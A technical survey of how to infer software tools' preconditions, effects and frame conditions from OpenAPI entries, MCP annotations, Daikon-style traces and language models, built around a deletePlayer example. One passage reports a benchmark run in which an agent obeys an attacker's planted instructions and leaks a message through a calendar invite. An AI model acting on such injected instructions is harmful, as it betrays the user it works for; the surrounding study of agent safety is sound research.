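# Inferring what software tools do from documentation, schemas, execution records and language models

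## What a tool's effect specification states and when it counts as correct

A tool effect specification, or contract, states what must be true before a program calls a software tool and what the call changes. A tool here is any operation that a program can invoke by name with arguments, such as deleting a record or sending an email. In a language-model agent, a language model chooses which tools to call and with what arguments. If the model misjudges a call, the agent can delete or send something that nobody can get back. Most tools come without a contract. They come with a schema, which is a machine-readable description of their inputs and outputs (mainly names and types), and usually with a few sentences of documentation. Anyone who wants a contract has to infer it from these, from records of past calls, from test calls, or from a language model's reading of all this material.

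*Systematic API Testing Through Model Checking and Executable Contracts* (Ribeiro, Mamede and Ferreira, 2026) uses the example of a tournament API that stores players, tournaments and enrolments, where an enrolment ties one player to one tournament. In a log for this API, one line records that the call `deletePlayer(42)` returned `200 OK`, the web's standard code for success. What did the call change?

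Player 42 is presumably gone, but the log line doesn't prove it. One service that Ribeiro and colleagues tested returned success codes for every request, even malformed ones. In a faulty version of the tournament system, deleting an enrolment produced the same HTTP response as in the correct version, but the tournament still listed the player. The log line also doesn't show whether player 42's enrolments still exist, whether a full tournament now has a free place, or whether anyone received an email about it.

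### Preconditions and postconditions

The usual form for answering such questions dates from 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that computer scientists now mostly write as {P} C {Q}. (Hoare put the braces around the program instead.) P is the precondition, C the program or call, and Q the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before C starts, Q will be true when C completes. For the log line, a first attempt would be:

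{player 42 exists} deletePlayer(42) {player 42 does not exist}

This triple guarantees less than it seems to. If player 42 never existed, the call may return an error, do nothing or damage the database, and the triple is still true. The triple also covers only calls that finish, since Hoare's rules can't be used to prove that a program terminates. This is a real gap for a tool called over a network, because a call that times out may or may not have deleted the player, and the contract covers neither case.

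The triple above also contains nothing about tournaments, enrolments or other players. A call that deleted player 42 and everyone else would satisfy it.

### Effects and frame conditions

An effect is a change that a call makes to state outside the caller. A robot planner has to work out the state after each action from a description of the action's effects. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) gave every action a name with parameters, a precondition, and two lists of facts. The delete list holds the facts that the planner can no longer rely on after the action, and the add list holds the facts that have become true. To predict the next state, the planner copies the current one, removes whatever matches the delete list and adds the facts on the add list. In this scheme, deletePlayer(42) has an empty add list, and its delete list contains "42 is a player" and "42 is enrolled in t" for every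 tournament t.

Any fact on neither list stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention because an earlier planner needed a separate axiom for every relation an action left unchanged, such as one for each box that did not move when the robot did. The difficulty of stating everything that stays the same is the frame problem, and a statement of what a call leaves unchanged is a frame condition. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995) later addressed the same problem for ordinary software procedures in *On the frame problem in procedure specifications*.

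The convention changes what an omission means. If an operation removes enrolments, leaving them out of a Hoare-style postcondition makes the contract incomplete, but leaving them out of a STRIPS delete list makes it false, because that omission implies that the enrolments survive. Frame conditions can also be explicit. In its model of the tournament system, *Systematic API Testing through Model Checking and Executable Contracts* (Ribeiro, 2026) attaches the line `UNCHANGED<<tournaments, enrolments>>` to postPlayer, the operation that adds a player. The line is reasonable there, but it would be wrong for a deletePlayer operation that also removes enrolments.

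Facts that follow from other facts are a further complication. A planner may record that two boxes are adjacent because of where each one stands, and it must delete that record once either box moves. Nilsson and Fikes handled this by storing each derived fact with the basic facts it depends on. "Tournament 7 is full" is also a derived fact, and deleting a player can make it false without any write to the tournament's capacity.

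### The running example as a contract

Ribeiro and colleagues write contracts in a language called GLACIER, which expresses conditions through observer calls, meaning read-only calls whose answers reveal the state. Their contract for deletePlayer comes to this:

```
DELETE /players/{pid}
requires:
  res_code(GET /players/{pid}) = 200
ensures:
  res_code(GET /players/{pid}) = 404
  res_body(@) = prev(res_body(GET /players/{pid}))
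```

The `requires` part is the precondition: asking for the player returns 200, so the player exists. Afterwards the same request must return 404, the code for "not found". In the last line `@` stands for the current call and `prev` for a value captured before it, so the call must return the record that it deleted. (The published listing has `req_body(@)`, the request body, in that line, though the accompanying text describes the returned player. Ribeiro (2021), in *Invariant-Driven Automated Testing*, a thesis on GLACIER's predecessor, uses the response body.)

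Now add one clause to the `ensures` part, a clause being one separately checkable condition:

```
  for e in res_body(GET /enrolments) :- e.pid ≠ pid
```

After the call, no enrolment on the list belongs to the deleted player. This clause is an illustration based on the running example's assumptions that deletePlayer removes enrolments and that the documentation mentions only the player. Ribeiro and colleagues do not report that their deletePlayer removes enrolments. They observe that their automatically generated contracts are partial and that a person generally has to add conditions linking enrolments to players.

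Observer calls make a contract executable because a tester can send the GET requests before and after the deletion and compare the answers. They also limit a contract to effects that GET requests can expose. For example, GLACIER cannot express that deletePlayer sends the player a farewell email if no GET request exposes sent mail.

### Effects that depend on arguments and state

For many tools, the name alone does not settle what a call does. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, drew up an effect table for the 24 email, calendar and file tools in AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents. Fourteen of the tools only read. The other ten differ in what determines whether a call reaches anyone besides the user:

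| What determines the reach | Tools |
|---|---|
| The tool itself: only the user's own data | create a file, append to a file, delete a file, delete an email |
| The tool itself: always another party | share a file |
| The call's arguments | send an email, create an event, add participants to an event |
| The stored state | reschedule an event, cancel an event |

An email leaves the organisation only if some recipient is outside it, so an accurate postcondition has to include that condition. The effect of cancelling a meeting is harder to describe because the call contains only an event identifier, and the participants are listed in the calendar. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's test runs, a cruder description caused the benchmark to miss a successful attack. A defence had removed the agent's email tool, but the agent followed an attacker's planted instructions and sent the attacker's message out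 by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark's check looked for an email, so it scored the run as a successful defence.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the deployment. Owiredu-Ashley classes appending to a file as irreversible because the test drive keeps no old versions, but notes that the same action would be reversible on a drive with version history.

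deletePlayer is state-dependent in the same way. Called on a player with no enrolments it removes one record, and on a player with three it removes four.

A shell tool, which runs any command the agent types, is the extreme case. One command might list a directory, another delete it, and a third upload it to a third party's server. Few postconditions hold for all of these commands, so a useful contract must be specific to the command. Labels fixed for a whole tool have the same weakness. These include the read-only and destructive hints that tool providers can attach under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for offering tools to agents.

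### Soundness and strength

A clause is sound if it is true of every valid execution. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. By one of Hoare's rules, a call that guarantees Q also guarantees anything that Q implies, so one true contract yields any number of weaker true ones. The weakest postcondition is "true", which every state satisfies, so it is sound but useless for deletePlayer and every other tool.

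A contract's strength, or completeness, is how much wrong behaviour it rules out. Testers estimate it with mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of the program that a good contract should reject. For example, a tester might call four mutants of deletePlayer on a player who has enrolments. The first does nothing, the second deletes the wrong player, the third deletes the right player but keeps the enrolments, and the fourth deletes the player, the enrolments and every tournament the player had entered.

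| Postcondition | Accepts the real tool? | Mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| true | yes | 0 of 4 |
| The player is gone | yes | 2 of 4 |
| The player and the player's enrolments are gone | yes | 3 of 4 |
| The player is gone and no other record changes | no | 3 of 4 |

The clause "no other record changes" is false here, though it is strong and many people would guess it from the operation's name. The contract in the bottom row rejects the real tool and accepts the mutant that keeps the enrolments, yet it catches as many mutants as the contract above it. A strength score therefore means little for a contract that fails on correct behaviour. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for inferred postconditions, counts a set of postconditions as correct if it passes all the provided tests, and as complete only if it also rejects every mutant. Passing the tests is a proxy for soundness, since no finite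 set of runs covers every valid execution.

A precondition can be too strong, excluding inputs that the code handles correctly. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a contract for it that requires the input to lie between "A" and "z" in the character table and guarantees that a lowercase letter becomes some capital letter. The precondition excludes "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition is too weak, because turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. A verifier, a program that tries to prove code consistent with its contract, accepted the contract despite both faults.

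This problem is common. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 verified contracts, most from language models and some from older inference tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both held on most valid executions and rejected most wrong outputs. The contracts were for short Java methods with available source code, an easier setting than a remote tool with hidden state.

Precision and recall apply the same concerns to a list of clauses. Precision is the share of inferred clauses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct clauses that the method inferred. Suppose the full contract for deletePlayer has five clauses:

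- the player exists beforehand
- the player is gone afterwards
- the call returns the old record
- the player's enrolments are gone
- all other players are unchanged

An inference program outputs the clauses on existence, disappearance and the returned record, plus "no other record changes". Three of its four clauses are correct, so precision is 75%. It finds three of the five correct clauses, so recall is 60%. Removing the false clause raises precision to 100% and leaves recall at 60%.

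Precision and recall both depend on how the contract is divided into clauses. Joining "gone afterwards" and "returns the old record" into one clause leaves the meaning unchanged but lowers precision to 67% and recall to 50%. Both figures also weight all clauses equally, so missing the enrolments counts the same as missing the returned record, although a tournament organiser would mind the lost enrolments much more.

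### Correct by which standard

All these measures require a reference that determines which clauses are correct. At least three things could serve as that reference: the documentation, the code's actual behaviour, and the designer's intention. These can differ. Suppose the designer of the tournament API wanted finished tournaments to keep their results, so that deleting a player would remove only enrolments in future tournaments, but the programmer forgot that condition.

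| Clause | Documentation ("Deletes a player") | Code | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is gone | stated | true | intended |
| All the player's enrolments are gone | absent | true | not intended |
| Enrolments in finished tournaments remain | absent | false | intended |

Which column matters depends on the use. An agent about to call deletePlayer needs to know what the code will do. A tester hunting for bugs needs the intention, because the lost results would count as correct under a contract copied from the code. A developer building on the API has reason to care about the documentation, because a provider may feel free to change behavior it never documented. Descriptions and code do disagree in practice, so the choice of column affects the scores.

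Published evaluations differ in the reference they use. *Generating executable oracles to check conformance of client code to requirements* (2024) computes recall against the properties that appear in Javadoc, the reference documentation of Java's standard library, so an inference technique is not penalized for missing an undocumented effect. Misu and colleagues instead build their tests from each method's reference implementation, so any bug in that implementation would become part of the standard. The review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) makes a related distinction between test oracles, which are checks of whether an observed output is correct. Some rely on an explicit description of intended behaviour, while others, including those derived from the current implementation, need no such description.

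Intended behaviour is the hardest standard to apply because often nobody wrote it down, and language models don't reliably supply it. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a model became worse at recognising correct assertions when the code beside them contained a bug. In one case it rejected an assertion because the method was "expected" to return −2, a value it had taken from the implementation. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which generating tests from faulty code cut fault detection from 25% to about 14%. Relying on faulty code is a serious problem for finding bugs, but it does less harm when an agent only needs to predict what a call will do, since a clause copied from that code can still accurately describe the fault.

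## What schemas and declared annotations reveal about effects

The easiest evidence to get about a tool is the description its provider has already published. For a web API, this is usually an OpenAPI specification, a standard-format file that lists the API's operations with their parameters and responses. A program can read the file without calling the API, so it doesn't risk deleting anything.

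### An OpenAPI entry, field by field

Pasqua, Corradini and colleagues (2026), in *CRUDinfer*, reproduce part of the specification of VAmPI, an open-source library API, including an operation that deletes a user. An entry for deletePlayer on the same pattern, with a few fields added for illustration, could look like this:

```yaml
/players/{pid}:
  delete:
    operationId: deletePlayer
    summary: Deletes a player
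    parameters:
      - name: pid
        in: path
        required: true
        schema: {type: integer, minimum: 1}
    responses:
      '200':
        description: The deleted player
        content:
          application/json:
            schema: {$ref: "#/components/schemas/Player"}
      '404':
        description: Player not found
```

| Field | Clause it yields |
|---|---|
| Path | The call concerns one player, whom pid identifies |
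| Method (`delete`) | Postcondition, by convention: that player no longer exists |
| `required`, `type`, `minimum` | Precondition on the argument: pid is present and is a whole number of at least 1 |
| `enum` (absent here) | Precondition on the argument: it is one of the listed values |
| Schema of the 200 response | Postcondition on the result: a successful call returns an object with the fields of a player |
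| 404 response | Precondition on the state, by inference: the player exists |

Only the clauses about the argument and the returned object are formal enough for a program to check directly. The 404 code comes with a line of free text and no condition, so a reader has to infer that a missing player triggers it. Some APIs also return 404 to hide a record from a caller without permission to see it. The list of codes may also be incomplete. If the API refuses to delete a player during a tournament, the entry should list a code such as 409 (conflict), but the absence of that code doesn't prove that the deletion would succeed.

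The clause about the result is formal but weak. An implementation that deleted player 42 and returned player 43's record would satisfy it.

### Links between operations and between parameters

Calling deletePlayer requires a pid. If the response of postPlayer contains a field with the same name and type, a program can infer a producer-consumer link, meaning that one operation returns an identifier that another one needs. Several test generators for web APIs, including the one by Pasqua and colleagues, use these links to decide which operations to call first.

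The link suggests a way to make a contract's precondition true, which is to create a player and pass on the returned `pid`. The precondition may still fail if someone deletes the player before the next call. Matching fields by name will also wrongly link players to tournaments if an API calls every identifier `id`, and it will miss a real link if the API returns `playerId` but expects `pid`. Providers can declare the connection themselves in OpenAPI's optional `links` field.

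Tools offered under MCP require the same guesswork. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's July 2026 revision, gives the example of a shopping tool `create_basket`, which returns a `basket_id` that `add_item` takes as an argument. The protocol treats both as ordinary strings and has no way to record that they belong together. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the same revision removed sessions from the protocol, so servers that need state across calls now pass such identifiers as arguments. This should make inference easier, because the arguments now show a dependence on earlier calls that a session could have hidden. Other conditions are still described in prose. For example, if baskets expire after a day, the guidance is to mention this in the description of `create_basket`.

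The parameters of a single operation can also depend on each other. Suppose a search for enrolments takes a start date and an end date. It needs both or neither, and the start date must be earlier than the end date. Both rules are preconditions. OpenAPI normally describes query parameters one at a time, so providers tend to put rules like these in the description text, if they write them down at all. MCP describes all of a tool's arguments in one JSON Schema, where the `dependentRequired` keyword can express that one date requires the other. But JSON Schema has no standard keyword for comparing the two dates.

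### What the HTTP method adds

Most of the effect information in an OpenAPI entry comes from the HTTP method. By convention POST creates a resource, GET reads one, PUT and PATCH update one, and DELETE removes one. The HTTP standard, RFC 9110 (2022), also sorts methods by two properties:

| Method | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|
| GET, HEAD, OPTIONS, TRACE | yes | yes |
| PUT, DELETE | no | yes |
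| POST | no | no |

An HTTP method is safe if its defined meaning is essentially read-only. It is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. PATCH, which has its own standard, is neither safe nor idempotent. Both definitions concern what the client asks for, so a server that writes a log entry for every GET request still complies. Idempotent requests can still get different responses. The first deletePlayer(42) may return 200 and the second 404, although the player is deleted after both.

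Pasqua and colleagues cite a figure of 8% for API operations in production that break the convention. The figure comes from *Assessing the Linguistic Design Quality of APIs of Distributed Systems and Microservices* (Dey, Cao and Palma, 2024). The closest match in that paper is that 64 of 809 operations (7.9%), drawn from 21 REST APIs, had an HTTP method that contradicted their own documentation. Dropbox accounted for 20 of the 64, and six of the APIs had none.

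Dey and colleagues compared methods with documentation and never called an API, so their figure doesn't show what the operations actually do. In a sample labelled by three outside professionals, their detector missed 8 of 19 real contradictions and wrongly flagged three other cases, so the true share may be higher.

One contradiction they give as an example is a POST request to a path ending in `bulk-delete`. This breaks the convention that POST creates things, but RFC 9110 allows POST for almost any kind of processing, so a client that follows the standard won't assume that a POST is harmless. A GET request that deletes something is much worse, because clients can send GET requests without asking for confirmation. Pasqua and colleagues also call this a common fault, and their tool tests what each operation does by calling it.

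### What the entry for deletePlayer leaves blank

The OpenAPI entry covers the five clauses of the full deletePlayer contract unevenly:

| Clause | Evidence in the entry |
|---|---|
| The player exists beforehand | the 404 response suggests it |
| The player is gone afterwards | the DELETE method suggests it |
| The call returns the old record | only the record's fields and types |
| The player's enrolments are gone | none |
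| All other players are unchanged | none |

That is a recall of two in five on a generous count. The entry also leaves open whether the API refuses to delete a player during a tournament and whether the provider can restore the record. Like the log line, it gives no information about freed places or emails.

The enrolment schema, elsewhere in the specification, contains a pid, so a careful reader can see that enrolments refer to players and will wonder what happens to them when a player is deleted. The API might delete the enrolments too, reject the request, or leave them pointing to a player who no longer exists. All three designs are plausible, and the enrolment schema could be identical in each.

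### What survives the move to an agent tool

An agent often sees only the tools that a converter has made from an OpenAPI file, not the file itself. *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs* (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes one such converter, ACE. It turns an operation's ID into a function name and the operation's parameters into arguments, keeping their types and whether they are required or optional. The tool's documentation combines the operation's description, the parameter descriptions and an example input.

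The HTTP method and the response codes are not on that list. ACE needs the method to send the request, and the model receives the codes as output after a call returns. A model choosing its next step would therefore see the name deletePlayer and the description "Deletes a player", but not the 404 response code, which hints at a precondition, or the DELETE method, from which it could infer that repeating the call is harmless.

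A written description can restore some of the lost information. If an operation has no usable description, ACE has a language model write one from the HTTP method, the operation ID and the parameters. This may work well when the operation follows the convention for its method, but could produce a misleading description when it doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether agents picked the right tool and filled in its arguments correctly, not whether they knew what the call would change.

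The argument schema is the best-preserved part of a tool's description, but it only determines whether a call is well formed. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) distinguishes interface validity (the arguments fit the schema) from execution validity (the call can run in the current state). The call deletePlayer(42) fits the schema whether or not player 42 exists.

In a pilot experiment, a model received the same information about its tools either as prose or as JSON Schema. With the schemas, the average number of malformed calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, but the average number of well-formed calls that did nothing for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Part of that rise is automatic, since a malformed call can't count as a well-formed but useless one. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters and completed no task in any condition, so the pilot is weak evidence about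 current agents.

An MCP tool definition has no dedicated field for preconditions on the state. If the description doesn't mention them, the agent learns about them from error messages, such as the protocol's example "Invalid departure date: must be in the future". These messages are good evidence about preconditions, but the agent sees them only after making a call.

### The four MCP hints

MCP does have a place for declared effects. A server can attach annotations to a tool, including four yes-or-no hints:

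| Hint | Question | Default | What the reassuring value would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool only read? | no | The call changes nothing |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, and not just add to it? | yes | Existing data survives |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | no | A repeat changes nothing further |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with an open world of outside entities? | yes | The tool stays within a closed domain |

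The defaults are deliberately pessimistic, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains in a March post on annotations. A client should assume that a tool without hints may change or destroy things and interact with external systems, and that repeating a call may repeat its effect. Under the STRIPS convention, by contrast, an action leaves unchanged anything its description omits. Many servers omit the hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

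All four hints are advisory. The July 2026 revision keeps annotations optional and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original design, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a flag would be if the client couldn't trust it. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call all of them hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them. A server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and still delete files, so the post recommends sandboxing or network controls wherever someone needs a guarantee.

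Even accurate hints are too coarse to show what deletePlayer does to enrolments or other players. They would mark the tool as destructive, idempotent, not read-only and, if it sends no email, closed-world. Those four values would be the same whether the tool deleted the player's enrolments, kept them, or deleted every tournament the player had entered.

The hints are also the same for every call, but an interest group is considering whether to evaluate some annotations at runtime and whether to allow them on a tool's responses.

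### What servers actually declare

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how providers use the hints. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a tool list from each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291.

At first sight coverage looks good, since 74.0% of the tools carry at least one hint. But a single publisher supplies 45.0% of all the tools and sets all four hints on every one of them. Without that publisher the picture changes:

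| Share of tools that | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| carry at least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| carry all four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| carry no hint | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| carry an applicable `destructiveHint` | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| declare themselves destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

A figure as low as 12.9% is partly to be expected if most tools only read data, because `destructiveHint` is meaningful only for tools that change something. About half of all tools set the hint but are also declared read-only. The real gap is among the 34.2% of tools that omit the hint, because an unknown number of them change data.

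Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so their census records the servers' declared annotations without testing whether they are true. It also leaves out the servers they couldn't reach and the 9,454 with no remote address, whose developers may annotate differently.

The census paper also lists information that the hints cannot express. There is no hint for how to check whether a timed-out call took effect, or for which operation would undo it. `idempotentHint` can mark a call as safe to repeat, but it can't supply an idempotency key, which is an identifier the server uses to recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice. A provider can include these things in a tool's arguments or description, but the agent then has to learn them separately for each tool.

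### Richer declarations by the author

If four hints are too coarse, authors could declare more. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated environment called EffectWorld in which every tool has one of four effect types:

| Effect type | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes a result from the arguments alone | work out the date of "next Friday" |
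| Read | looks at the state without changing it | find events, list emails |
| Write | makes a change that someone can correct later | create or move an event |
| Destructive | makes a change that nobody can take back | delete an event, send an email, place an order |

The last two types differ in their consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the sender's mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it.

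Each tool also has an idempotence flag, since writes differ in whether repeating them changes the result. Moving an event to Friday twice has the same result as moving it once, but creating an event twice produces two events. The third declaration is a pair of footprints, which are patterns for the resources a call reads and writes. For example, the tool that updates an event reads and writes `event:{event_id}`.

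In this style, a declaration for deletePlayer could be:

```
effect:      destructive
idempotent:  true
reads:       player:{pid}, enrolment:*
writes:      player:{pid}, enrolment:*
```

The declaration uses an asterisk because the call's arguments don't identify the enrolments. It provides more information than the OpenAPI entry or the hints. Its write footprint serves as a frame condition, which means the call must leave every tournament record and every player other than pid unchanged. EffectWorld uses this reading to determine which calls can be reordered without changing the outcome.

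The footprint also warns that enrolments may change, but not how. A tool that deleted every enrolment in the system would match it too.

Such declarations take little work to write, since each tool needs only one effect type, one flag and a few patterns, but they may be inaccurate. Kovalenko and Redchych created the tools and the declarations together, which left little room for mismatches. A provider whose documentation omits the enrolments could easily omit them from the footprint too and, as with a STRIPS delete list, the omission would make the declaration false.

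### Does effect information change what agents do?

EffectWorld can check a recorded run against the declarations without a human judge. A run is effect-safe if the user confirmed every destructive call and the agent read the relevant state before each write and never repeated a non-idempotent write. On one set of test tasks, an untrained 4-billion-parameter model made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation.

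Training on EffectWorld runs raised the same model's task success from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The habit of asking for confirmation transferred less well. Models that had never seen the effect labels tied it to particular tool names and lost much of it with new tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

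*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) found much larger effects from a different kind of change. After a timeout, an agent can't tell whether the server carried out the call, so reasoning can't guarantee the right next step. Retrying deletePlayer is harmless whether or not the first call succeeded, but retrying postPlayer might create a second player.

Wang compared a conventional interface with an "effect-aware" one, keeping the task, the model and the fault the same. The effect-aware interface had features such as idempotency keys and writes that go through only if the record hasn't changed in the meantime. Across three recent models, it cut duplicated effects by 56.9 percentage points when responses got lost, and unsafe changes by 50.0 points when data or permissions changed partway through a task. Each comparison used 72 matched pairs of runs. The reduction in duplicates was smaller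 for the GPT model than for the other two. Wang caused the faults deliberately, so these numbers don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

The effect-aware interface also had the server enforce limits on a tool's effects, so Wang's comparison can't separate the value of that enforcement from the value of knowing the effects. With a working idempotency key, the server prevents the duplicate even if the model ignores everything it has read about the tool. Labels alone had a small benefit in EffectWorld, which suggests that enforcement may matter more, but EffectWorld tested much smaller models and measured whether they asked for confirmation, not whether they avoided duplicates.

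## Inferring likely invariants from recorded calls

A provider can leave an effect out of a tool's description, but the effect still happens when someone calls the tool. Records of past calls, or traces, may therefore contain evidence that the description lacks. A trace lists calls with their arguments and results, and sometimes the state before and after each call.

Daikon is the best-known program for turning traces into contracts. It reports likely invariants, which are properties that held in every recorded execution but nobody has proved. In an early trial described in *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution*, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) ran Daikon on programs by the computer scientist David Gries whose correct invariants were already known. Daikon rediscovered those invariants.

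### How Daikon works

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes the mature version. A helper program instruments the code by adding instructions that write out the values of variables whenever a procedure starts or ends. Properties that hold at every recorded entry become likely preconditions, and those that hold at every recorded exit become likely postconditions.

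Daikon then generates candidates from 75 templates. Some concern one variable, such as x = a or a ≤ x ≤ b. Others relate two or three, such as x ≤ y, "x is a member of y" or z = ax + by + c. The variables include arguments, return values, stored fields and the results of read-only methods. Daikon also adds derived variables, which are expressions that may not appear in the program, such as the element `a[i]` derived from an array `a` and an index `i`. The number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 variables already make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

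Daikon then checks each candidate against the recorded calls one at a time and drops it at the first counterexample (Nimmer and Ernst, 2002, *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*). False candidates tend to fail early, so the running time depends mainly on how many candidates survive. Earlier algorithms either scaled poorly or reported too few properties, so Perkins and Ernst (2004) developed faster ones in *Efficient Incremental Algorithms for Dynamic Detection of Likely Invariants*.

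Finally, Daikon removes the remaining candidate invariants that follow logically from others or could easily have held by chance. It can also skip comparisons between unrelated variables, such as a temperature and a time.

Daikon writes orig(x) for the value that x had at the procedure's entry, much as GLACIER uses `prev`, so a postcondition can relate the new state to the old one. Ernst and colleagues give the example of a stack, a list in which items enter and leave at the same end. The stack keeps its items in an array, and the variable `topOfStack` holds the position of the last one. For the method `isFull`, Daikon reports:

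```
topOfStack == orig(topOfStack)
theArray[] == orig(theArray[])
```

These are frame conditions, and they show that `isFull` changed neither the position nor the contents of the array in the recorded runs. Nimmer and Ernst obtained a conditional effect for a method that removes the top item: if `topOfStack` was at least 0 before the call, it is orig(topOfStack) − 1 afterward.

### Five deletions worked by hand

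Suppose a log of the tournament API contains five successful calls to deletePlayer, with the number of players and enrolments before and after each one:

| Call | pid | Players | Enrolments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 120 → 119 | 310 → 310 |
| 2 | 17 | 119 → 118 | 310 → 310 |
| 3 | 88 | 124 → 123 | 335 → 335 |
| 4 | 63 | 123 → 122 | 335 → 335 |
| 5 | 105 | 131 → 130 | 352 → 352 |

None of these players had entered a tournament. Here are six of the many candidates that the templates produce, where a plain name stands for the value after the call:

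| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
| pid = 42 | fails at call 2 |
| enrolments = 310 | fails at call 3 |
| players = orig(players) − 1 | survives, and is true |
| players < orig(players) | survives, but follows from the line above |
| pid < players | survives by accident |
| enrolments = orig(enrolments) | survives by accident |

The last line is the false clause that matters. According to it, deleting a player leaves the number of enrolments unchanged, which a reader of the documentation would also assume.

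Daikon's chance filter could suppress "pid < players", depending on the number of calls and the limit the user sets. The filter estimates how likely a property would be to hold in random data, and Daikon reports the property only if that probability is below the limit. As a crude version of this test, treat "pid < players" as a coin toss on each call. Five successes in a row have a probability of about 3%, so a limit of 1% would suppress the candidate. After seven calls, the probability would be 0.8% and the candidate would pass. The clause about enrolments passes much more easily. If the count after a call could equally well be any of 100 values, five matches in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion.

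The filter is right in the sense that the matches are not coincidental, since deleting a player without enrolments does leave the enrolments unchanged. The problem is which calls the log contains, and no test of chance can correct that.

If a sixth call deletes player 51, who has three enrolments, the total falls from 352 to 349 and the false clause fails. If the log also records how many enrolments the deleted player had, Daikon can use its three-variable template to find a better clause: the new total equals the old total minus that player's enrolments.

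Recording that number would have helped even without the sixth call. It was 0 in all five calls, so Daikon could report "the player has no enrolments" as a precondition. The clause about enrolments is true under that precondition, but the resulting contract is too narrow because it leaves out the calls with the most serious consequences. Still, a careful reader would notice the odd precondition and see that nobody had tried a player with enrolments. Ernst and colleagues make the same point with a stack example, in which Daikon reported that the stack never contains a null (an empty reference). The stack allows nulls, but the tests had never added one.

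### How many calls it takes to see the cascade

If a share p of deleted players have enrolments, and the log is an independent random sample of n deletions, the probability that the log contains no such player is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 50, this is about 8%.

| Deleted players with enrolments | Chance that 50 traces include none | Traces needed to bring that chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|
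| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

One such trace refutes the false clause, but establishing the true one takes several, because the chance filter suppresses patterns with too few examples. Even if 5% of traces involve a player with enrolments, the probability that 50 traces include five or more is only about 10%.

Real logs can be much worse than a random sample. A test generator often creates a player just to delete it, and a new player has no enrolments, so even a million such traces would contain no cascade.

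Tests that run every line of code can have the same problem. Nimmer and Ernst give an example from `Vector`, a class in Java's standard library that holds a growable list. Its method for printing the list crashed if the list contained a null. Their test suite, which they describe as complete in code coverage, never tried a null. Daikon reported that the elements were never null when the method started, and this suspicious precondition led them to the bug. Similarly, a test could run all the code of deletePlayer, including an instruction to delete every matching enrolment, on a player with no matching enrolments.

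### Early studies of accuracy

Nimmer and Ernst tested the overall accuracy of Daikon's output on 11 Java programs totalling 2,449 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines. They ran Daikon on each program's tests and inserted its output into the code as annotations. Then they ran ESC/Java, a static verifier, which analyses code without running it. Where necessary, they edited the annotations until ESC/Java could confirm them and confirm that the program would not fail with errors such as an array index out of range.

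ESC/Java confirmed 530 of Daikon's invariants and failed to confirm 24, most of which were true but beyond what ESC/Java could prove. Nimmer and Ernst had to add 55 that Daikon had missed. These counts give a precision of 96% and a recall of 91%.

These numbers are impressive, but the study's design favoured Daikon in two ways. Nimmer and Ernst measured Daikon's output against the set of annotations that required the fewest changes to it, out of the many sets that would have satisfied the verifier. They also extended the weaker test suites, some of which made only three or four calls per method. They often worked out which case to add from an invariant that ESC/Java couldn't confirm. In one suite, for example, every test of division with negative coefficients had used −1 as the numerator. Someone with a fixed log from a remote tool can't improve the data this way, and has no source code for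 a verifier to check.

Tests of a whole system tended to produce good invariants straight away, while unit tests, which check one component in isolation, did poorly. Unit tests make few calls and concentrate on boundary cases, so their data don't resemble normal use. This is a reason to prefer logs from real use over a provider's unit tests, provided the logs are large enough to include rare cases.

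Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, compared Daikon's output with the contracts programmers had already written for 25 classes, some from widely used libraries and some by students. Daikon produced more than 19,500 clauses. About a third were incorrect or irrelevant, so a reviewer would have to weed out some 6,500. Daikon found around five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers had written, but only about 60% of the programmers' own.

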